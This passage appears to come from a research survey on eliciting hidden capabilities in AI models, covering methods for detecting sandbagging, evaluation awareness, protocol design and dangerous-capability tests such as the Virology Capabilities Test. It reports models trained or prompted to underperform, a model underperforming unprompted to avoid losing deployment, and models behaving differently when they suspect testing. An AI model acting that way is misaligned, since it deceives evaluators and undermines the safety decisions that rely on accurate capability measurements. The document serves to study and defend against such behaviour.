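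The table gives percentage accuracy for organisms made from a base version of Mistral and from one trained to follow instructions. The last row gives results for the researchers' own method, which trains a few selected attention heads.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.03 | 50.27 | 60.81 | 25.41 |
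| Five examples | 57.84 | 51.35 | 26.76 | 28.11 |
| Noise injection | 15.62 | 15.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.24 | 21.46 | 55.19 | 33.95 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.16 | 17.78 | 58.43 | 29.41 |
| Selected heads | 52.27 | 51.62 | 57.08 | 39.19 |

The benchmarks in this study are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The circuit-broken models scored near zero after noise injection, which suggests that they gave no readable answers. Prefill worked on three organisms and failed on the fourth, so testing a method on a single organism can give a very misleading estimate of $r$.

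Fine-tuning did worse on the password-locked models than two methods that only change the prompt, which seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues. The results may be compatible, because Niyigaba and colleagues used small numbers of demonstrations, and the earlier study needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Prompting may also have succeeded more because the locks were weak than because the method is strong. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that they made no special effort to protect their own locked models against clever prompts, so those models are a poor test of prompting.

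Niyigaba and colleagues also gave four larger models an instruction and an incentive to underperform, without changing the models' weights. This table shows accuracy on MMLU in per cent.

| Model | No elicitation | Prefill | Five examples | Noise injection | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.25 | 30.75 | 15.58 | 33.00 | 64.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.25 | 67.75 | 73.00 | 56.45 | 57.05 |
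| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.25 | 42.25 | 51.33 | 45.90 | 60.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.50 | 27.75 | 20.00 | 40.70 | 74.45 |

Only fine-tuning helped every model, but its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for Llama. Changing only the prompt got at most 31% from Mistral-24B, less than half of what fine-tuning got. With Qwen3-32B, five examples beat fine-tuning by 16 points.

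The researchers' own method, a latent intervention, switches off selected attention heads. They ran the model on the same 400 questions with an honest prompt and with one that encourages underperformance, and measured how strongly the heads' outputs varied together. Within groups of heads that normally work together, they picked those that lost the most connections when the model underperformed, and set their output to zero just before the answer. As a sham control, they switched off the same number of random heads, repeating this 20 times for each of three random selection methods. Switching off the selected heads recovered more accuracy than switching off the average random set in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, and lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points.

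Training small adjustments to those heads, instead of silencing them, gave 76.80% on Llama, with a standard deviation of only 1.59 points. However, the method needs a contrast between honest and underperforming behaviour. A tester who only suspects a model of sandbagging could create this contrast by telling it to underperform, but spontaneous sandbagging may not use the same heads. The comparison also leaves out the usual form of activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's vectors, as in the experiments with image generators.

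### Counting soft prompts

Because fine-tuning can add some ability as well as reveal it, Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, leaves the weights alone and uses soft prompts, the trained vectors with which Fu and colleagues looked for better prompts for VLMs. Nordby's addition is to count how many vectors a behaviour needs. For a model $M$, task data $D$ and an acceptable loss $T$, the conditional distance is

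$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)\le T\,\},$$

where $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss with $n$ trained vectors. A behaviour that needs one vector is close to what the model already does. If no number of vectors is enough, the model may be unable to produce the behaviour from any input.

In one test, small language models had to repeat a string indefinitely. For one-token strings, the loss of a model with 160 million parameters fell from 23.5 without a soft prompt to 0.177 with one vector and 0.0007 with four. For nine-token strings, the loss was 0.370 with 16 vectors and 0.004 with 64. If the acceptable loss is 0.01, the model needs two to four vectors for the short strings and between 17 and 64 for the long ones.

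Nordby also tried soft prompts on ordinary next-token prediction, the task the models were trained on. Even 64 vectors did not improve predictions on familiar text, as expected for a model already performing at its full ability.

A long soft prompt can supply part of an ability, as can a steering vector fitted to pictures of the target. A failed soft prompt is hard to interpret because training may not have found the right vectors. The measure is most useful for comparing models or tasks under the same training procedure, and it requires access to the model's weights.

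### Scoring worse than a guess

Neuropsychologists sometimes use a forced-choice test to judge whether a patient is faking memory loss. A patient who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance. A score far below chance suggests the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them.

On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.25\times0.75}\approx4.3$. Guessing produces a score of 16 or lower, about two standard deviations below the average, only about 2% of the time, so such a score suggests that the model is avoiding correct answers. The evidence is weaker if the tester ran many tests, since some would score that low by chance.

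A model that prefers one answer position can appear to be avoiding correct answers. If B is the right answer to only 12 of the 100 questions, a model that always chooses B will score 12 regardless of its ability. Shuffling the options for each question rules out this explanation.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the forced-choice test on three small language models. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would give 10%. When the models were told to underperform, their lowest score in any subject was 15.6%, still above chance. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring certain answer positions, choosing E or F 58% of the time. The instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions where E was correct.

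Two of the models could avoid right answers when given a different instruction. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4%, and Phi also scored below chance in every subject. Llama still did not fall below chance. The forced-choice test therefore failed for different reasons in different models.

Cacioli suggests looking for a shift in the distribution of answer letters instead, which would have caught Llama immediately. But this requires honest answers for comparison, which a tester may not have for a model they suspect of hiding an ability. Larger models may also respond to the content of the options rather than their position. A normal score is weak evidence that a model isn't hiding an ability, because a model that imitates a weaker one, as the password-locked models do, need not score below chance.

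In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that testers could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from harmless ones, but that training on a correct demonstration brought out the hidden performance.

### Do deployed models hold back?

In the experiments so far, researchers either trained the models to hide an ability or told them to underperform. Evidence on whether released models withhold abilities without such training or instructions comes mostly from artificial scenarios. In one from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Mistral Large searches through files and can find a developer's note saying it will not be deployed if it does too well on a maths test. It underperforms in this setting, although nobody tells it to.

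*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a similar note, which presents each question as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation and tells the model that it must score low to remain deployed. The paper compares the model's answers to the same questions with and without the note. It points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because the model's true ability may be unknown. The comparison partly solves this problem, since better answers without the note would show that the ability exists, but it can't detect a model that underperforms in both conditions.

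To hide an ability only during tests, a model must first recognise a test, and recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute studies this before models are released, and published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test. This figure doesn't show whether the model performed any worse, so it does not establish sandbagging.

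OpenAI alignment researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their results. Telling them the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. These were tests of safe behaviour, so the finding may not hold for capability tests. It suggests that testers should check what a model believes a test is measuring, as well as whether it recognises the test.

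*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers a tentative counterexample to the first finding. It reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 behaved differently when told it was being tested, but this is not evidence that it withheld an ability.

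Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internals as well as its output. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked an internal sign of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, the 43% figure can't be used to correct any test score.

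Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to catch sandbagging. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. A model that can do so much unwritten reasoning might also deliberately underperform without any sign of it in its text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

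### Images and sound

The elicitation experiments in this section all used text, so they did not test whether the methods transfer to images or sound. The closest experiments with images are by Fu and colleagues and by Park and colleagues. Fu and colleagues trained soft prompts for vision-language models but had no independent proof that a prompt could solve the task. Park and colleagues knew exactly which images their generators had trained on, but had no password that would unlock the generators' best performance.

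The results could differ for VLMs because a visual ability depends on several parts of the model. A few demonstrations or a prefilled answer might elicit a house number that the language model has learned not to report. Neither can recover digits that the vision encoder no longer passes on, unless the training also changes the encoder. Researchers could first lock a VLM's ability to read house numbers, use the password to check that it can still read them even when the digits are edited, and then test whether demonstrations with shop signs unlock the ability.

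## How to design an elicitation protocol

No single method brings out every hidden ability, so a tester has to try several and decide what order to try them in, how much to spend on each and when to stop. She should decide this before seeing any results, because otherwise she can keep searching until she gets the answer she expected. The UK AI Security Institute gives its researchers a checklist for such experiments, and METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published guidelines on elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds more detailed advice agreed among ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. This guidance mostly concerns text models and agents, so a tester of multimodal models has to add steps for images.

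### The claim, the user and the budget

"The model can read house numbers" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, given $200 and one week, a person with no technical training can use the model's ordinary paid service to read the number of a described house in at least 80% of street photographs.

The claim has to specify a user because people differ in what they can get out of a model. According to the AI Security Institute, malicious users vary in elicitation skill, in the subject knowledge needed to write prompts and judge outputs, and in computing resources. A tester might therefore set one budget for an amateur and another for a team of engineers with the model's weights and $50,000.

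An evaluator may have less access to the model than the user she is worried about. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (such as fine-tuning on one's own data or seeing the probabilities of output tokens) and white-box access (full access to the model's internals). It reports that two outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had less than a week to test it, and that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Someone who stole the weights would have white-box access, so a week of black-box testing can't show what they could do.

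The International Network recommends preregistration, in which the team documents and approves its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it starts work with the model. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. For elicitation, the plan should include the claim, the budget and the stopping rule.

### What to change, and in what order

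The tester first runs the standard protocol as a baseline for measuring gains, then changes one thing at a time. She leaves fine-tuning until late because it alters the model itself, which makes a gain harder to interpret. In the table, API means the interface through which outside users send requests to a model.

| Step | What the tester changes | Access | Cause of a low score it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
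| Standard run | Nothing | API | None (baseline) |
| Image | Resolution, crops, marks | API, or weights to change the resizer | Lost detail, clutter, trouble giving positions |
| Instruction and examples | Wording, answer format, task scope, solved examples | API | Misread question, format errors, omissions |
| Tools and attempts | Crop tool, code, longer reasoning, more tries | API and an isolated computer to run code | Failed search, too little computation, chance errors |
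| Safeguards | A version without safety training or filters | Special arrangement with the developer | Refusals |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Fine-tuning service or weights | Withheld answers, unfamiliar formats |
| Internal readout | Nothing | Weights, or an interface that exposes internal vectors | Shows whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model did not use it |

Even the baseline can be wrong, because companies that run the same model may set different limits on input length or store the weights at lower precision. The International Network therefore advises trying a few questions first and comparing the results with published scores. Testers who run a VLM themselves should also save each image exactly as the encoder received it. Running the test without any images shows how much of the score comes from the text.

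If the tester crops an image by hand, the result supports the claim only if the user would crop it too. A user could crop ten photographs to the green door but not a million, so a claim that the model can search a million photographs requires it to find the door itself.

The AI Security Institute asks its researchers to try every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. When a task includes images, they should also ask for a direct answer, because step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B much worse at matching squiggles.

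A larger computing budget helps more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six text models far more tokens than tests usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 percentage points on average. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, which already had a generous limit, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points.

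The models could also submit new answers after the first. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. The person looking for a house has no answer key, so only the condition without feedback resembles her situation. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer.

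A model may still have an ability even if fine-tuning fails to raise its score. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some mundane reasons. The model may do a task better in its own, non-human way than by imitating human demonstrations, or it may need more examples than the tester has.

Testing each change separately shows which obstacle it removes, but it can miss how changes affect one another. In the experiments with video generators, solved examples made repeated attempts more effective. The tester should reserve part of the budget for combining the changes that worked.

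### Reading the failures

A low average score doesn't show why the model failed, so someone has to read the transcripts. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them and found refusals, faulty tool use, and mistakes characteristic of the models.

METR divides failures into three kinds, including spurious and real failures, and treats each differently. Spurious failures, such as a refusal, a crashed tool or a scoring program that rejects "No. 127", have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Testers should fix these wherever they appear, even in the final test, or count the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix. If the VLM receives a sharp, enlarged crop of the plate and still reads 121, the tester can try to improve the model's performance during development but must not correct any such failure in the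 final test.

The third kind of failure comes from a tradeoff, where fixing one task may harm another. A VLM told to zoom in on everything may read more plates but make more mistakes about which houses are next to each other. The tester can either treat such failures as spurious or try to fix them during development and accept those that remain.

METR's approach aims to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve without making the tester do all of it. If a little fine-tuning would remove a refusal, she can count it as fixable and move on. The estimate will be too high if she counts too many failures as fixable, and METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that testers may wrongly treat some failures as spurious. METR also describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it published them. A careful report would give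 the final score both before and after adjusting for the failures judged fixable.

Some patterns in the results suggest that the test is faulty. METR expects success to fall gradually from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. With house numbers, the tester can vary the height of the digits from 200 pixels to 5 to create this range of difficulty. If the model fails at 200 pixels, she should first suspect the prompt or the software. If it succeeds at 5, it may be guessing from the neighbouring house numbers.

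### When to stop

METR lets testers stop development once they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important ones.

For computing budgets, a tester can adapt a measure that McFadyen and colleagues use to describe whether a score has levelled off. If $y(T)$ is the score with a limit of $T$ tokens, the growth at the limit is

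$$g=\frac{y(T)-y(T/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below 1 point weak. If the score rises from 60.0% to 60.2% over the last doubling, $g$ is about 0.7 and she stops. If it rises to 61.0%, $g$ is 3.3 and she continues. With five attempts at each of 100 questions, a rise of 0.2 points is a single extra success, so the rule is only as good as the number of runs behind it. A flat curve also applies only to the tools and prompts in use. Another tool could make it rise again.

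### Testing the winner on new questions

The best of fifty equally good prompts can look 11 points better than it is, but even a narrow search produces this kind of error. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 50% and the tester tries each on 100 questions. Each score then has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

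$$50+1.54\times5\approx58\%.$$

The errors are rarely independent, because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the average inflation falls from about 8 points to about 4. The tester usually doesn't know the correlation, so she can't subtract a correction. She has to run the best-scoring prompt again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

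According to the International Network, tuning on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets.

1. An exploratory set of two to five questions, for trying things by hand.
2. A tuning set with 70 to 80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set with 20 to 30%, which the tester uses only for the final result.

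With 500 questions, that could mean sets of 5, 375 and 120. If the model gets about half of the 120 evaluation questions right, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 9 points, too wide to tell 50% from 55%. With 400 evaluation questions, it would be plus or minus 5 points. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of a set usually matters more.

With images, the tester should split the data into tuning and evaluation sets by photograph rather than by question. Otherwise, an evaluation question may be about a photograph already used for tuning. An outside body can also keep the test data secret, as NIST, the US standards agency, does in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, whose first tasks include video events.

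Keeping the evaluation set separate conflicts somewhat with METR's advice to fix spurious failures in the final test. A tester can do both if she fixes only faults such as a crashed tool and does not use what she saw in that test to improve the prompt.

### What 300 failures rule out

Suppose the model fails in all 300 attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops below 5% when $p$ exceeds about 1%. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 1%. When every attempt fails, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

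The bound holds only if the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 photographs also make 300, but if the model fails on a photograph once, it will probably fail on it again. In the worst case, the 300 attempts count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 10%.

A success rate below 1% can still matter if a user can make many attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing all 300 attempts in a test. A user who makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly get a success, but also needs a way to recognise it. The 1% bound also applies only to the protocol that the tester used. If the software shrank every photograph until the digits were illegible, the 300 failures are no evidence about what the model can do with a sharp crop.

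### Telling elicitation from teaching

Suppose fine-tuning on 50 photographs of house numbers raises a VLM's accuracy from 10% to 80%. The training may have brought out an existing ability to read house numbers or taught a new one. The tester can't tell which from the training method alone. Li and Liu point out that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does. According to Donoway and colleagues, accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly separate the two cases either. Three further experiments can give better evidence.

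She can reduce the number of examples. If five photographs raise accuracy nearly as much as 50, the examples probably didn't teach the model the skill, because five plates may not include every digit. A need for many examples is less informative, since even the password-locked models needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

An evaluator can also train the model on a different task with the same answer format, such as naming the colours of parked cars. If the model then reads house numbers it previously failed to read, the training can't have taught it the digits, because the training data contained none. The training must have removed some other obstacle, such as a habit of refusing or of writing long answers. If training on colours doesn't help, the model may still be able to read house numbers, because a model can withhold one skill and not another.

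The third experiment uses a weaker model as a control. The tester picks one that can't read even large, sharp digits and trains it on the same 50 photographs. If it also reaches 80%, the photographs are enough to teach the skill, and the first model's gain is poor evidence of a hidden ability. If it stays near 10%, the photographs alone don't explain the first model's gain, but that model could have learned faster rather than already being able to read plates.

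A tester with access to the weights can also use soft prompts, as Nordby did, to leave the model unchanged. Whether the model is changed matters less if the budget in the claim covers labelling 50 photographs and fine-tuning the model on them.

### Why not ask the model?

Asking a VLM what it is bad at and testing only that would take much less work. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tried this with 27 open and 6 proprietary models. They described one kind of visual task at a time, showed two examples with their images, and asked what percentage of 100 new questions the model would answer correctly. They compared these predictions with each model's actual accuracy on 11 kinds of task, such as counting, reading text and judging depth.

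The open models predicted 84% accuracy on average and reached 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and reached 87%, but it predicted its lowest accuracy on finding small details in large images, where it reached 94%.

The models were also poor at ranking tasks by difficulty. The open models' predictions correctly indicated which of two kinds of task was harder only 52% of the time, and when Kim and Moon asked them directly which they would do better on, they were right 42% of the time. Going by other models' average accuracy gave the right answer 94% of the time. Other models' test results are therefore a far better guide to where to look for a model's weaknesses than asking the model itself.

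Most models also incorrectly predicted how image conditions would affect their accuracy. Of the 27 open models, 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three. Most predicted a larger drop in accuracy from blur than actually occurred. A tester who relied on these predictions would choose the wrong image conditions to investigate.

The probabilities that models assign to their own answers are somewhat more informative than their stated predictions. Kim and Moon averaged these probabilities over five questions of each kind, without using the correct answers. They then measured how well the averages followed each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, after removing what it shares with other models. The correlation was 0.26. For the stated predictions it was 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero. Even 0.26 is weak, and the probabilities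 were available for only two of the six proprietary models. They could help a tester decide where to put more effort, but they can't replace the test.

Kim and Moon compared the predictions with performance under fixed prompts. Predicting performance under stronger elicitation is probably harder still, and a model hiding an ability might give a false answer.

### Cost and comparison between models

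The cost of trying every combination grows quickly. Four versions of each image, five prompts and three sets of tools make 60 protocols. With ten attempts at each of 400 questions, that is 240,000 runs, or $4,800 at an assumed 2 cents each.

A cheaper plan is to set aside 100 questions for evaluation and try all 60 protocols once on 60 of the remaining 300. The tester then runs the best three protocols once on all 300, and the best of those ten times on the evaluation questions. This takes 5,500 runs and costs $110. However, the first round may discard the best protocol, because a score on 60 questions has a standard deviation of more than 6 points at 50% accuracy. The International Network also recommends starting with small runs, mainly to catch faults early, but considers it an open question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations are good practice.

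When a tester compares two models, a shared prompt may suit one better, but if each gets its own prompt, the difference in scores may reflect how hard the tester worked on each. The International Network recommends always keeping the scoring the same, and letting prompts and settings differ when the goal is to find out what each model can do. In that case, the tester should give both models the same budget, including her own working time, and also report their scores under the standard protocol.

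The size of the shared budget also affects the comparison. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large token budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate progress. They recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget.

### Can the result be wrong?

One objection to elicitation is that it makes claims about hidden abilities impossible to refute, because whenever a model fails, someone can say that a better prompt would have worked.

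If a tester states a budget, others can test her claim. For example, she might report that nobody with $200, one week and API access can get the model to read more than 20% of the house-number plates. If another team reaches 60% on new photographs within the same limits, her claim was false. If she had written only that the model "can't read house numbers", the two teams could keep arguing about whether the second team's method was fair.

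In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week, because METR accepts that one of 100 untried strategies might unexpectedly do so. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their result.

Even with a $200 budget, a negative result is uncertain, because nobody can try every method that the money would buy. The result deserves more confidence if the same methods often succeed on models with a known hidden ability. METR suggests checking this by running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, but does not require it. A negative result also needs a date, because new tools and cheaper computing increase what the same $200 can achieve.

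## Dangerous-capability assessments that involve images, sound and screens

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs. If the test finds the ability, they add safeguards, and better elicitation would seldom change that decision. If it finds nothing, they may argue that the model needs fewer safeguards because it can't do the harmful thing, but that argument fails if the test missed the ability. An understated score on an ordinary benchmark mostly hurts a company's prestige, but here it can lead the company to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and a company can't take back weights it has published.

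### Thresholds and safety margins

Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can answer 50% of the questions on an image-based test. Under the standard protocol, the model scores 42%. With the company's earlier models, better prompts and tools added up to 10 points, and the margin of error is 4 points. A determined user might therefore get 56% from the model, so the company can't yet say that it is below the threshold. If $S$ is the measured score, $g$ the expected gain from better elicitation, $u$ the margin of error and $T$ the threshold, that claim needs

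$$S+g+u<T.$$

With these numbers, only a score below 36% would be low enough. The 14 points between 36% and 50% are the safety margin.

The weakest part of this calculation is $g$, because it is based on gains that people have already found. With images, the gains can be far larger than 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on VisualNeedle rose by almost 40 points once the model could crop the picture. A company that based its margin on text tests would have set it too low to cover that gain.

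### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a widely used biological test that includes images. The nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced it in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), it has 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists, about practical laboratory problems. Many combine text with an image. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material and chose methods that could serve both legitimate research and misuse.

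Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Tossing a coin for each statement would earn credit only 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. The rule also exaggerates differences in knowledge. On questions with seven statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, earns credit 21% of the time, compared with 48% for someone who is right 90% of the time.

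For the expert baseline, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1% and that the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. The virologists answered questions from their own subfields that they had not written or reviewed. AI Frontiers reports that, among the first models tested, GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and OpenAI's o3 95%. The paper that introduced the test reported an accuracy of 43.8% for o3.

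Scores have risen since then. The table gives 2026 results, in per cent, from the two companies' system cards, SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Tester | VCT score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 52.0 | Content filters off, no refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | about 54 | Content filters off, no scaffold |
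| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 55.8 | Refusals earn no credit |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.1 | Refusals count as correct |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 57.8 | Content filters off, refusals left out |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 58 | Updated test software |

All of the newest models in the table score far above the companies' thresholds for this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats a score as notable once it reaches the expert average, and OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts. Better elicitation can't change the fact that these models have passed both thresholds. The table doesn't show which of them is best, because with 322 questions, a score of 58% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way.

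AI Frontiers argues that companies are starting to set such thresholds too high. About four in five of the virologists in the baseline would fall below OpenAI's 31% threshold, even though virologists have enough skill to cause significant harm. A model could therefore know as much as a typical virologist and still not raise concern.

### How developers elicit these scores

A model can score lower because it refuses questions it could answer. OpenAI uses probes to find refusals and counts them as correct, which raises Astra's VCT score from 55.78% to 63.11%. If the refused questions had earned no credit before, the model refused about 7% of the test. Excluding those questions, as SecureBio does, would give a score of about 60%, but this method can mislead if a model refuses harder or easier questions more often. Counting refusals as correct avoids this problem but gives only an upper bound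 for that run. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on the ability that other prompts, fine-tuning or scaffolds might reveal.

On a text-only test of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, whether Astra falls below OpenAI's 80% threshold depends on how refusals are scored. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%) and gave refusals or evasive answers to 16. Counting those 16 as correct raises its score to 90%. A reader who saw only the unadjusted score would conclude that the model lacks the ability.

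The alternative is to test a helpful-only version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, because refusals had lowered results on its tests for known weapons. A helpful-only version gives real answers to questions the released model would refuse, but Anthropic's snapshot differed slightly from the released model and still occasionally refused or underperformed. Removing refusals also does not always raise a score. On one test of protein prediction, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, so OpenAI reports the higher figure.

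The test software matters too. Anthropic updated its version of VCT so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. With the new software, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and the margin of error supports that.

None of these adjustments concerns the images. In their accounts of VCT, the two system cards do not mention a crop tool or the size of the images the model received, and they give one score for text and image questions together. SecureBio also plots results for the text-only questions separately. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for the text questions, leaving out 172 questions with images, and warns against reading the result as a score on the full test.

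Those 172 questions are more than half of VCT, so a single overall score can hide a large weakness. A model that answered 80% of the other 150 questions correctly but only 39% of the image questions would score 58% overall. Sharper or larger images might raise its score considerably.

Epoch AI found that benchmarks of automatically graded questions made up around 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and finds that all three are weak at listing elicitation conditions.

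Outside testers can check a developer's work, but they work quickly and the model may change during testing. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused sensitive biological tasks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI replaced that variant with one that refused every such request.

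### Where a missed ability would matter most

Since current models have passed the VCT thresholds, poor elicitation is most likely to cause errors in claims about more advanced abilities. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not to replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. OpenAI similarly concludes that Astra reaches the company's High level in biology but not its Critical level.

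The automated tests behind these negative conclusions mostly use genetic and protein data, so poor image quality can't explain the low scores, though ordinary elicitation problems still can. On one of OpenAI's prediction tests, Astra scored 0.528 with Python, web search and 5,000 labelled examples, and the provisional threshold is 0.600. It came much closer to the threshold there than on another test, where its best score was 0.45 and the threshold is 0.75. If the four tests for the Critical level are equally relevant, a developer should spend its remaining elicitation effort on the first of these two tests.

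Anthropic also relies on expert testers, who found that Mythos 5.1 converged on the same designs, made errors of scale and presented overly optimistic plans. These faults are reasons to doubt that the model can replace a specialist. But the testers used helpful-only versions, which have had their refusals removed, and Anthropic notes that such versions may have these faults to a greater degree. Removing refusals may therefore have made the model look weaker in these respects.

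### A trial with novices

VCT measures how well a model answers expert-written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 also had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

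Participants had laptops and smartphones, and a four-hour course before the trial introduced them to vision tools. Those with access to AI could upload images to the models, but 40% never did.

In the group with AI, 5.2% of people completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

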